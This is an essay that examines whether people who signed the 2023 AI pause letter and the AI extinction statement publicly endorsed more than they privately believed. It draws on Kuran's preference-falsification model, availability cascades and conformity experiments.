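# Did signatories of the 2023 AI risk statements endorse more than they believed?

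## The two 2023 statements and what a signature can mean

In the spring of 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months (the pause letter). Two months later another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority (the extinction statement). Both organisations invited researchers, executives and public figures to sign. Many of the best-known people in the field signed one or both texts, and both organisations have presented the names as evidence of how worried experts are.

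The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the signatures match the signatories' private beliefs, meaning what they would say in a secret ballot with nothing to gain or lose. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. His theory implies that the people who publicly endorse a view can come to outnumber those who privately agree with it.

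### The pause letter

The central demand of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is that all AI labs immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The letter says the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies do not act quickly. It asks labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. It also calls for a longer list of policies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

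The letter's case for the demand includes a few assertions, for instance that AI systems competitive with humans "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". But its most alarming material consists of questions: whether to let machines flood the information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to build minds that might replace us, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". A person can answer no to the last question while thinking the risk is tiny, much as one can refuse to risk a house fire without expecting a fire. The letter gives no probability and does not use the word "extinction".

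Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the letter, complained that it conflates propaganda and lost jobs with losing control of the future, which is a different kind of problem and needs different remedies. This makes it hard to infer what a signer believed from the signature. One signer may want the pause because of misinformation and think the talk of replacement is science fiction, while another may fear loss of control and think six months would achieve nothing.

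Most signers also could not change the wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study written for a course at MIT, reports that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publishing the letter. In an early mailing-list repost of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the signatories at the top were Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

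The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and Struckman and Kupiec give that as its publication date. The Future of Life Institute also counted from that day in its press release of 21 September, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which put the six-month mark at 22 September. But Fortune (2023) reported the letter on 29 March, with more than 1,100 names, and the institute's FAQ mentions an embargoed version that reached social media too early. Most likely, the institute dated the text 22 March, gathered names under embargo, and reached the general public about a week later. The later date is the relevant one for any question about who could see whose signature.

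The reported signature counts differ partly because they come from different dates, but they do not rise steadily over time. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 on 31 March 2023. Less than two months after the letter's date, Struckman and Kupiec gave over 50,000. WIRED gave nearly 35,000 in August, and the Future of Life Institute gave "more than 30,000" in September. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a stored version of the letter's web page, has the counter at 33,705 in February 2026. By May, the institute's *FLI Open Letters* showed 31,810, and the letter's own page still showed that number in August 2026.

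The falling total suggests that people were counting different things. Before publishing a signature, the Future of Life Institute verifies it by email, filters for spam and duplicates, and has staff review it. Mowshowitz noted a backlog in the first days. The 50,000 may well be the number of names submitted, and the lower figures the number that passed vetting, though neither the institute nor the MIT study confirms this. The best current figure is the institute's own 31,810. Most of these people filled in a public form without being invited by the institute, so the figure is not a count of AI experts.

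Some early signatures on the open letter were forged. The names of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the embargo lifted. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Anthony Aguirre of the institute said both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing the Guardian, adds two more forged names: the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, who publicly opposed the letter. Forgeries inflate the number of signatures, but they don't show whether signatories endorsed more than they believed, because the people named had endorsed nothing.

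Four researchers who objected to the letter that week, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had not signed it, though the Reuters headline could suggest they were signatories with second thoughts. The institute had cited their work in the letter's references. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas as given and served the priorities of the institute's supporters. Dori-Hacohen objected that AI could worsen risks such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people means claiming their support only for a single sentence. The researchers' objections show open disagreement in the field, but they also aren't evidence of what signers privately thought.

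### The extinction statement

The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is far shorter. It declares in 22 words that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date, policy, or account of how extinction would happen. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both sign honestly, provided that the first thinks a 1% chance of extinction warrants that priority.

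Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted the center's statement to be short. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports him explaining that a short text could unite experts who disagree about particular dangers and remedies, and that a menu of 30 interventions would dilute the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, was more critical, arguing that company heads could sign the statement without limiting their own options because it called for no concrete action. Both may be right, but either way the statement was easy to agree to, so its list of signatures is weaker evidence of strong belief than the same list would be under a more demanding text.

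The organisers sometimes described the sentence in stronger terms than its wording supports. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence people signed calls the two risks priorities alongside each other, which does not imply that they are equally large.

According to Roose, the center first shared the text with a few high-profile experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed by its release. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) placed Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list, and the center's page lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic after them. The center confirmed signatories by email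 or personal contact. TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* noted that the center invited only AI scientists and "notable" figures to sign. The notable figures included the musician Grimes.

The two lists of signatories overlap less than one might expect. Bengio, Russell and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto signed both texts. Musk and Wozniak signed only the first. Matt O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected a voluntary pause. Several top people at those companies still signed the second text. Altman had said the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. His signature in May therefore implied no support for a pause, whatever he privately believed about extinction. Anyone who pools the two lists will credit people with positions they had publicly rejected.

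### Hidden concern, and its excess

The center's stated purpose was to change what people felt able to say. It wrote in the preamble that voicing concern about the most severe risks can be difficult, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when people know it and also know that the others know it.

Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private, and that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". He told O'Brien that people had been "silently speaking among each other". David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped promote the statement, said that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction, and that scientists held back because they feared seeming to believe in conscious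 or magical machines. Supporters of the pause letter had similar hopes. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute that he backed it to make experts' growing fears known to the world.

These people were all promoting the texts, so they had reason to want to believe that the texts revealed what experts already thought. Hinton's case is stronger evidence, because he left his job at Google that month, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers, and resigning is a bigger sacrifice than giving an interview. But his resignation can't show how many of the other 350 signatories had been hiding their views.

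If Hendrycks was right, people endorsed less in public before May 2023 than they believed in private, and the signatures closed part of that gap. The same process may also lead people to endorse more than they believe. Once enough respected people have spoken, staying silent may become awkward, and people who feel little concern may sign as well. One list could therefore reveal some signatories' private concern and overstate that of others, with worried people signing early and less worried people signing later.

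Overshoot in extent means that too many people endorse the claim. It is the number who endorse it publicly minus the number who would endorse it in a secret ballot. Say 100 researchers receive an invitation, 60 sign, and 45 of the 100 would vote yes in secret. The overshoot is 15. That is a net figure:

overshoot = (signers who would vote no) − (non-signers who would vote yes)

In the example, 25 signers might privately disagree with the statement while 10 people who stayed silent privately agree, which again gives an overshoot of 15. If 25 silent people agreed instead, the overshoot would be zero, but 25 signers would still not believe what they signed. So finding that the profession as a whole is as worried as the list suggests would not show that every signer believed the statement.

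Overshoot in degree means that people endorse a stronger claim than they hold. For example, a researcher might think that the risk of extinction from AI deserves a well-funded research programme but not a priority comparable to nuclear war. If she signs the extinction statement anyway, her concern is real, but the public gets an exaggerated idea of it. The pause letter leaves much more room for this than the extinction statement because it combines a policy, a timetable and a set of fears in one text that people must sign or decline as a whole.

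### Five readings of a signature

The simplest reading is full agreement: the signer would vote yes, in secret, on each part of the text.

A second possible meaning is agreement on balance, where the signer rejects some parts but would still vote for the whole. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded that Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, signed the pause letter while saying that he did not agree with everything in it. The Future of Life Institute conceded within days that not all the letter's signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". This is not falsification, particularly when the signer announces the reservations, but it does produce overshoot in degree if onlookers assume the signer agrees with every line.

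Instrumental signing means signing a text one does not fully accept in order to produce an effect, such as press attention or regulation. Nearly everyone who signs an open letter wants some effect, so wanting one is not enough to qualify. Tallinn's stated aim of publicising experts' fears, for example, is compatible with full agreement. Critics of the extinction statement suspected the executives who signed it of something closer to instrumental signing. VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* quotes Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who saw the statement as a way for companies like OpenAI to draw attention away from data consent and false outputs. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quotes the research engineer Dylan Baker, who called it "self-serving hype". Neither critic offered evidence of what the executives believed in private,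 and a company head can profit from a warning and also believe it.

Bandwagon signing is signing because others have signed or are expected to, for the social reward or to avoid a social penalty. It is the only one of the five readings that fits Kuran's mechanism. Both campaigns created an opportunity for it by listing eminent signatories first. Bandwagon signing is different from learning, however. An engineer who sees Hinton's name, reconsiders and becomes worried has changed her private belief, so her signature is sincere even though she would not have signed alone.

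Last, the text may be weaker than the signer's belief. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, signed the pause letter although he thought it did not go far enough. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the same and refused to sign. Signers like Soares help offset any who endorsed a stronger claim than they believed. The extinction statement probably has a good number of signers like him, because its wording commits them to little.

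A signer can agree fully about the danger while treating the six-month pause as a way to get attention, so the evidence has to be assessed separately for each claim.

| Reading | Answer in a secret ballot | Other evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | Yes to every part | Unprompted support for the specific demands, before and after signing |
| Agreement on balance | Yes to the whole, no to some parts | Objections to named passages, stated at the time |
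| Instrumental signing | No to the text, or to the part that matters | A stated aim that does not depend on the text being right; indifference to who else signed |
| Bandwagon signing | No | Signing that varies with how many others have signed and who will see the name; retreat once the mood changes |
| Text weaker than belief | Yes, and yes to something stronger | Complaints that the text is too mild; support for tougher measures |

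Instrumental and bandwagon signing are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both kinds of signer can vote no in the secret ballot. They differ in why they signed, but their own explanations are unreliable because most people would sooner admit to strategy than to following a crowd. Timing helps somewhat, since those who signed the pause letter weeks before its release had fewer public signatures to follow than those who joined in April, although an invitation can mention who has already agreed. Later conduct is ambiguous too, because someone who drops the cause may never have believed in it or may have learned something new. An experiment at the moment of signing would be more informative than either. An organiser could randomly show some invitees the famous names and hide them from others, offer some a public signature and others a confidential one, and then ask everyone in an anonymous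 follow-up what they believed. If the names raised public signing but left both confidential signing and anonymous belief unchanged, social pressure would be the natural explanation. If they raised all three, people had been learning from one another.

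## How Kuran's model produces more public support than private belief

Kuran developed his model to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. In September 1977 a CIA study found Iran stable and the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates that the Shah would put down the uprising. The Shah was in exile by January 1979. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that such misjudgements happen because people who dislike a government hide their dislike for as long as the opposition looks weak. Nobody can then tell how many others are ready to turn against the government, and a small event can set off a very large change.

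Before a revolution, people publicly support the opposition less than they would like to. Afterwards the incentives reverse, and people who preferred the old government have reason to publicly support the new one. Kuran uses the same equations for both periods. An open letter with more support than it would get in a secret ballot resembles the situation just after a revolution.

### Reputation against integrity

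The model puts every possible way of running the country on a line from 0, the government's position, to 1, the opposition's. Each citizen has a private preference x, which Kuran defines as the position she would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference y, the position she expresses. For an open letter, 1 could mean endorsing the text and 0 rejecting it. Someone who agrees with most of the text but has real doubts might have x = 0.7.

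She picks the y that gives her the highest total of two kinds of utility:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is reputational utility, which is what she gains or loses from other people because of the position she expresses. If s is the share of the public supporting the government and S the share supporting the opposition, she gets f(s) for siding with the government and F(S) for siding with the opposition. Each function rises with its side's share, because members of a movement give each other company, support and a sense of importance, and each is above zero even when that share is zero. A position strictly between the two sides gives her no reputational utility, because parties treat people who depart from their positions harshly.

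N is the utility of integrity. It grows with 1 − |x − y|, so it is highest when her public position matches her private one and falls as the two move apart.

The shares S and s give influential people more weight. Kuran's example is a lieutenant stationed in the capital, who counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. On the extinction statement, Geoffrey Hinton's name would count for more than an unknown engineer's.

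Kuran deliberately leaves out how much she would enjoy living under the new order. Her own voice barely affects which order wins, so he assumes that she ignores the effect. Gordon Tullock's 1974 theory of revolution leaves this out too, but it also has no integrity term. Tullock's citizens therefore switch as soon as the other side offers greater rewards, even if they find its programme abominable, while Kuran's switch only when the extra reward outweighs the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. That discomfort is greater for people who disagree more, which is how Kuran explains why some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after the Shah had fallen.

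People have to choose before they know what everyone else will do, so they act on the share of support they expect the opposition to get, Sₑ. Siding with the government is worth f(1 − Sₑ) + N(1 − x), and siding with the opposition is worth F(Sₑ) + N(x). The private preference at which the two are equal depends on expected support, and Kuran calls this relationship the threshold function, x(Sₑ). People with x above the threshold endorse the opposition, and people below it endorse the government. The threshold falls as the opposition's expected support rises, so the more popular a position seems, the less people need to agree with it before they endorse it.

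Before Kuran, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) used thresholds to explain riots, where joining gets safer as the crowd grows because the police can catch a smaller fraction of it. People differ in how much safety they need before they join, so two groups with nearly identical opinions can act very differently. Suppose one of ten researchers will sign a letter unprompted, another will sign once there is one signature, another once there are two, and so on up to nine. All ten sign. But if the researcher who needed one signature is slightly more cautious and needs two, only the first researcher signs.

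The last ingredient is the distribution of private preferences. Let g(x) be the share of people whose private preference is higher than x. Actual support for the opposition is then

S = g(x(Sₑ))

The level of support people expect determines a threshold, and everyone above it declares support. If their number matches what people expected, nobody has a reason to change and the system is in equilibrium. If it is higher, people raise their expectations and more of them join, which is the cascade.

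### From no public support to unanimity

Kuran works through several versions of a country that starts with no public opposition. In the most stable one, 70% of people have a private preference above 0.25 and 20% have one above 0.5. Suppose a rumour spreads that 70% will back the opposition. At that expectation, the threshold for backing it is a private preference of 0.5, so only 20% do. People lower their expectations, even fewer back it, and support returns to zero. In a secret ballot between the two parties, the 20% who are closer to the opposition would presumably vote for it. Its public support is zero, an overshoot of minus 20 points.

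He then changes one thing at a time:

| Situation | Stable levels of public support for the opposition | Expected support needed to leave zero | Where support ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure government | 0 | No level is enough | 0 |
| Private discontent grows | 0 and 0.8 | More than 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The opposition also gets better at rewarding supporters | 0 and 1 | More than 0.2 | 1 |
| It gets better still | 1 | None | 1 |

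The last three rows have the same private preferences and differ only in social rewards. That difference raises the opposition's eventual support from 80% to 100%. The extra 20% are the people least sympathetic to the opposition, who publicly support it because the alternative has become too unpleasant. Kuran notes that some of the revolution's supporters in the final row have private preferences close to 0.

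Private conviction alone can't start the process. In one variant, discontent grows until 20% of people agree with the opposition completely (x = 1), yet zero public support is still an equilibrium because each of them would lose too much by going first. Once they have reason to expect more than 15% support, everyone comes to support the opposition publicly. In another variant, the opposition becomes much better at rewarding supporters while few people privately agree with it, and public support rises to 5% and stops. Unanimous support would also be an equilibrium there, but nothing raises expectations enough to reach it.

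In Kuran's account, a revolutionary leader can help in part by raising Sₑ. He does this by spreading the belief that almost everyone privately wants change, even if he doesn't know the true figure. He can also try to change private preferences or make joining more rewarding. The organisers of the extinction statement had a similar aim, as they wanted to create common knowledge of experts' concern. In the model, such a process can push public support beyond private belief.

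These cascades may not be common. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations of Kuran's model to investigate why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. A burst of several hundred signatures in one spring therefore doesn't prove that a cascade occurred. The signatories may simply have agreed with the text.

### The supporters a revolution inherits

Kuran discusses overshoot most directly when he explains why new revolutionary regimes turn on their own followers. Iran's Islamic government executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives in the demonstrations against the Shah. This makes little sense if people revolt because they want the new order. Kuran argues that the new rulers are right to suspect that some of their supporters privately favoured the old order when they joined and might desert them. Many people in the crowds shouting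 against the Shah had done well under him and stood to lose from rule by clerics. The new leaders had just watched the Shah's support collapse and could imagine the same happening to theirs.

He mentions a milder parallel from research on how inventions spread, in which some people adopt a new technology before they are convinced it is better than the old one.

People also revise their own histories. After a revolution it is prudent to exaggerate one's contribution, so many people claim that they lost faith in the old order and began taking risks for the new one earlier than they did. Similarly, more people claim to have voted for the winner of an election than did. Former officials of a fallen government say they served only out of fear, which is no doubt true of some. But anyone who counts such claims as evidence of preference falsification will overestimate how common it was.

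Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. An anonymous survey can correct such mistaken expectations only if people see the results. Czechoslovakia's government polled its citizens, but reminded researchers in its bulletin that the results were "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

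### A worked example

Kuran's curves are illustrations, without formulas, so a small invented example helps to show when overshoot appears. Spread private preferences evenly from 0 to 1, so that half of the people would vote yes in a secret ballot. Let each side offer the same fixed reward, plus b times its share of public support. Let integrity be worth c times the closeness between what a person says and what she thinks. Leaving out the fixed reward, which cancels, endorsing is worth bSₑ + cx and rejecting is worth b(1 − Sₑ) + c(1 − x). A person endorses when the former is larger, which means when

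x > 1/2 + (b/2c)(1 − 2Sₑ)

If people expect an even split, the threshold is one half and everyone says what they think. If they expect more than half to endorse, the threshold drops and some people who privately disagree come in. Because preferences are evenly spread, the share of people above the threshold is one minus the threshold, and so

S − 1/2 = (b/c)(Sₑ − 1/2)

until S reaches 0 or 1. Each round of revised expectations multiplies the distance from one half by b/c.

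Let b be half of c, so that people care more about integrity than about having company. If everyone expects 90% support, actual support is 70%. If they then expect 70%, it falls to 60%, then 55%, and so on towards 50%. The expectation of a landslide fades, and there is no overshoot.

Now let b be twice c. If people expect 51% support, they get 52%, then 54%, 58%, 66%, 82% and finally 100%. Half of them would still vote no in secret, so the overshoot is 50 points. Had they started out expecting 49%, the text would have ended up with no public supporters, even though half the population privately agreed with it. The model by itself therefore doesn't favour overshoot over its opposite, since a two-point difference in what people first expected decides which one happens.

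A minority view can also gain everyone's public support, but expected support has to start higher. If b stays at twice c but private preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, only 37.5% would vote yes in secret. Expected support must then exceed about 58% for the cascade to run upwards. If it does, everyone endorses, and the overshoot is 62.5 points.

In this example, expectations can create overshoot only if the social reward outweighs integrity (b greater than c). That result depends on the two sides being otherwise equal. Suppose b is again half of c, but endorsing carries a small bonus of 0.1c whatever others do, perhaps because it makes a person look responsible. Support then settles at 60%, an overshoot of 10 points. The bonus alone adds 5 points, and people's responses to one another add the other 5. This happens without a cascade or heavy pressure on anyone. A small reputational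 advantage for endorsing is therefore enough to produce a modest overshoot, though a dramatic overshoot still requires people who value social reward more than integrity.

### Differences between a revolution and a letter

Citizens in Kuran's formal model could state their exact views, but he assumes that they never gain by doing so, so they always side fully with the government or the opposition. He calls giving intermediate positions no reputational reward "an extreme simplification". In the example, when b is half of c, a person with x = 0.5 gets c from saying exactly what she thinks and 0.75c plus the fixed reward from joining either side. She therefore prefers to take a side only if the fixed reward is at least 0.25c.

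A researcher asked to sign an open letter has several comfortable middle positions. She can ignore the email, sign and publish her reservations, or write her own statement. Ignoring the email is the easiest. Readers of the pause letter could see who had signed but not which of the hundreds of people the institute approached had declined, so refusing rarely did anyone much public harm. In the example with b at twice c, someone who disagrees with the text completely gets 2c from joining a unanimous list, while staying silent preserves her integrity, worth c. She would need only half the reputational reward of signing for silence to be just as attractive. A letter should therefore produce less overshoot than a revolution in which the crowd demands to know which side you are on. The exception would be a small circle, such as one laboratory or one company's leadership, where people know who declined.

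The assumption that each person ignores her effect on the outcome also fits some signatories better than others. It is reasonable for the thirty-thousandth person to sign the pause letter, but not for Yoshua Bengio or the head of a large AI company, whose signature could change the news coverage and perhaps the policy. Kuran's model leaves out people who sign to bring about such changes, since its citizens never act to influence the outcome.

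Expected support counts as well as visible support, so early signatories may also have been influenced. Someone who received the extinction statement before its release had no published list to look at, but might have signed because she guessed that famous people would be on it. In principle, expectations alone can drive a cascade, with every name added before the public sees any of them.

In Kuran's model of the 1989 cascade, private preferences stay fixed. That may be reasonable for a revolution lasting a few weeks, but it is hard to accept for a debate about a new technology, because people learn much of what they know about the subject from one another.

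### Cascades about risks

Ten years later, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein dropped that last assumption. They wanted to know why the public and the government sometimes become very alarmed about hazards that the evidence suggests are small. They named the process an availability cascade, after the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a cascade, people voice a fear, which puts more examples of it into circulation and makes it seem more plausible to the next person.

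Kuran and Sunstein's longest case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls that grew up around a disused canal containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 local newspapers ran frightening stories, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised her neighbours. New York's health commissioner and then President Carter declared emergencies. People who questioned the alarming studies were accused of taking part in a cover-up. In 1980 the state's governor appointed a panel to review the evidence. The panel endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings had little or no effect on events. That year Congress passed a law providing $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies by several health bodies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

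Part of a cascade like this one can be reputational, meaning that people endorse the alarm because they want approval or fear censure. Support for moving residents away is then, in Kuran and Sunstein's words, "greater than one would find if officials were polled through a secret ballot", which is overshoot. They separate misstating what one wants (preference falsification) from misstating what one thinks is true (knowledge falsification). Someone signing the 2023 texts could likewise exaggerate her support for a six-month pause, her estimate of the danger, or both. Kuran and Sunstein also count milder distortions, such as keeping quiet about a doubt or overshooting in degree by presenting mild concern as intense fear.

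Some of the motives they list are ordinary. When nearly everyone seems to think a place is deadly, people may agree simply to avoid having to explain at length why they don't. Another motive is what they call reputational insurance. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless might still call it dangerous, in case the public later decides that it was and asks who failed to warn them. An AI company executive could sign a statement about extinction for the same reason. This would be preference falsification without any visible pressure. The theory would then be harder to test, because the absence of pressure would no longer count against it.

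Kuran and Sunstein write that all these forms of falsification were "plainly" present at Love Canal. They give plenty of evidence that residents were frightened, that doubters met hostility, and that officials mostly agreed or said nothing, but they infer what the silent officials privately thought. Love Canal therefore illustrates conditions in which public alarm could exceed private belief, but their account doesn't show how large the gap was or how much of the alarm was sincere.

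They also allow that social pressure can hide a real danger. If people treat anyone who warns about global warming as a fanatic, those who are worried will keep quiet, and an activist who breaks the silence does everyone a service. The mockery that David Krueger recalled from before May 2023 fits this pattern.

### When beliefs themselves move

The other part of an availability cascade is informational: people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and they mean what they say. Kuran and Sunstein draw on models of this herding published in 1992 by Abhijit Banerjee and by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. They illustrate it with a chain of friends. Ames seems to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes it because Ames does, Cotton starts to take it seriously because both of them do, and by the time Entin hears about it, he assumes that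 so many friends can't all be wrong.

Suppose a group of sensible researchers is judging a danger that is equally likely to be serious or minor, and each has one private clue that is right two times out of three. They announce their views in turn, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by her own clue. The first two get clues pointing to a serious danger and say it is serious. The third gets a clue pointing the other way, but she can work out that the first two clues point to a serious danger, which puts its probability at 67%. She sincerely says the danger is serious. She would have said this whatever her clue was, so the fourth learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position and says the same. A thousand people could follow, and their unanimity would still rest on two clues. If the danger is minor, there is a one in nine chance that the first two researchers are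 both misled and everyone else follows them.

The third researcher would also vote yes in a secret ballot, so public support does not exceed private belief in this informational cascade. The signatures are good evidence of what people believe but poor evidence of whether it is true. In a reputational cascade, they are poor evidence even of what people believe. Critics who call the 2023 lists groupthink could mean either kind of cascade, and a survey of private belief can detect only the reputational kind.

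An informational cascade needs people who have little reliable information of their own. Kuran and Sunstein note that well-informed people may remain unmoved. AI researchers know a lot about how their systems work, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so they may rely on one another's judgment more about that risk than about technical questions. But they also know that a colleague may have signed because others did, and can partly discount that signature.

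In practice the two kinds of cascade reinforce each other. Kuran and Sunstein imagine that C privately doubts that Love Canal is dangerous but says that it is, to avoid seeming stupid or callous. D hears that everyone is alarmed and becomes sincerely alarmed too. She would have felt safe if she had known C's real opinion. Over a longer period, doubts that people were afraid to express may stop occurring to anyone. This makes overshoot harder to measure, because it can shrink when private belief rises as well as when public endorsement falls. A secret ballot held years later might find that people closely agree with a text even though they exaggerated their support when they signed it.

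### What the theory predicts

Almost any rapid growth in support can look like a cascade in hindsight. Macy and Evtushenko list studies that have used related ideas to explain revolutions, audience booing, crime sprees and failed stock market listings. Testing whether public support in the 2023 signatures exceeded private belief requires observations that would differ depending on whether people were learning from each other or revealing worries they already had.

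| Observation | If people signed under social pressure | If they learned from other signatories | If they revealed existing worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement among later signatories | Lower than among early ones | High, but with less evidence of their own | High |
| Pressure to sign | Present, or at least expected | Unnecessary | Unnecessary; earlier pressure favoured silence |
| Support once the pressure lifts | Falls without new evidence | Holds until new evidence arrives | Holds |
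| Recollections of earlier views | Move towards whatever is now respectable | Include a change of mind | Match records from before the letter |

The prediction about later signatories follows from the threshold. In the example where support climbs from 52% to 100%, the last 18% to join all have private preferences below 0.18. The order in which real people signed would not match their private preferences so closely, because they also differ in how much they care about other people's opinions. *Now out of Never* remarks that people with high thresholds may be unusually vulnerable to social pressure. A late signatory could be a timid believer who waited until it was safe, which would be evidence against overshoot. If everyone expected a long list from the start, early and late signatories might not differ at all. Comparing the two groups is informative only if it uses what people privately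 believed, because the date of a signature doesn't show whether someone was timid or unconvinced.

Pressure strong enough to make many people misstate their views should leave some evidence. Colleagues would ask non-signatories to explain themselves, employers or funders would favour those who signed, and at least a few people would complain afterwards. Reputational insurance weakens this test, since signatories may only have imagined the pressure. But a theory that attributes signatures to pressure when it exists and to fear of future pressure when it doesn't can explain any signature. If interviews and contemporary records contain no sign that refusing had bad consequences, large-scale falsification becomes less likely, though isolated cases remain possible.

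The worked example gives a rough idea of how fast public support falls when pressure lifts. If support is unanimous at b = 2c and the social reward is then cut to b = 0.5c, support drops to 75% in the first round and 62.5% in the next, and then approaches one half, with no change in anybody's private opinion. An informational cascade can also collapse quickly because it rests on so little evidence, but new information is needed to break it. A fall in support is harder to see with signatures, because a signature stays on the website after the signatory has lost interest. Only a deliberate withdrawal, or later words and actions that conflict with the text, would reveal the fall.

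Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, reports that several people told him in early 2025 that they had never liked diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and couldn't have said so until then. He takes them at their word. But Kuran's theory gives reason for doubt, since people who had quietly approved of the programmes in 2021 might well say the same thing in 2025 if disapproval had become the respectable view. Stronger evidence of falsification comes from a senator who voted against confirming a friend of Sunstein's. When she asked him why, he replied, "more people supported you than voted for you." He was admitting that his vote didn't match his view, and he had little to gain by making that up.

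The same problem affects anyone who asks the 2023 signatories what they used to think. If concern about AI has become more respectable since they signed, those who hesitated may remember having been worried all along. Those who were sincerely worried may say they only wanted to start a discussion if that concern has become embarrassing. Kuran praises Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution for relying almost entirely on documents written before 1789, because Tocqueville had found that Frenchmen of every background tried to conceal what they had thought before the Revolution. The equivalent evidence for the 2023 texts would be what signatories wrote and said before they signed, or within days of signing.

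## Experiments and field studies of endorsing what one does not believe

Kuran's model assumes that people will publicly endorse something they don't believe if enough others endorse it. Psychologists had evidence for this decades earlier. In an experiment published in 1951, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had given the same plainly wrong answer. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports that 32% of participants' answers in these rounds were wrong, and that 74% of participants gave at least one wrong answer. People who compared the lines alone made almost no mistakes.

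If the participants who answered wrongly still believed what they saw, endorsement exceeded belief by about 32 percentage points in Asch's experiment. But his participants had to answer, and the correct answer was easy to see, whereas a researcher who receives an open letter about AI can ignore it and cannot check whether AI will cause human extinction. Later experiments are closer to the researcher's situation in one respect or another.

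### Praising what one privately doubts

Willer and colleagues wanted to know where the pressure to conform comes from. They suspected that people who go along with a group insincerely then criticise dissenters to look sincere. They call this false enforcement.

In their first experiment, 52 undergraduates rated wines at computers in groups of six. Each student believed the other five were rating the same wines, but software generated the others' answers. Each student had three cups of non-alcoholic wine. A and B were identical, and C had added vinegar. Four fake tasters, most of whom claimed to have taken a popular wine class, gave A high marks and ranked B below even C. The student rated the wines next, in view of the whole group. The fifth fake taster then disagreed with the other four and gave A and B the same mark.

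Finally, the students graded one another's skill as tasters. Half of them, chosen at random, believed the group would see these grades, and the other half believed the grades were anonymous. Of the 51 students in the final data, 27 had conformed by rating B below A. Among these 27, those who expected the group to see their grades graded the four who had agreed with them above the dissenter, while those who believed their grades were anonymous graded the dissenter higher. Both halves had seen the same wine ratings, so learning from the group can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that people sometimes publicly back a judgement they privately doubt.

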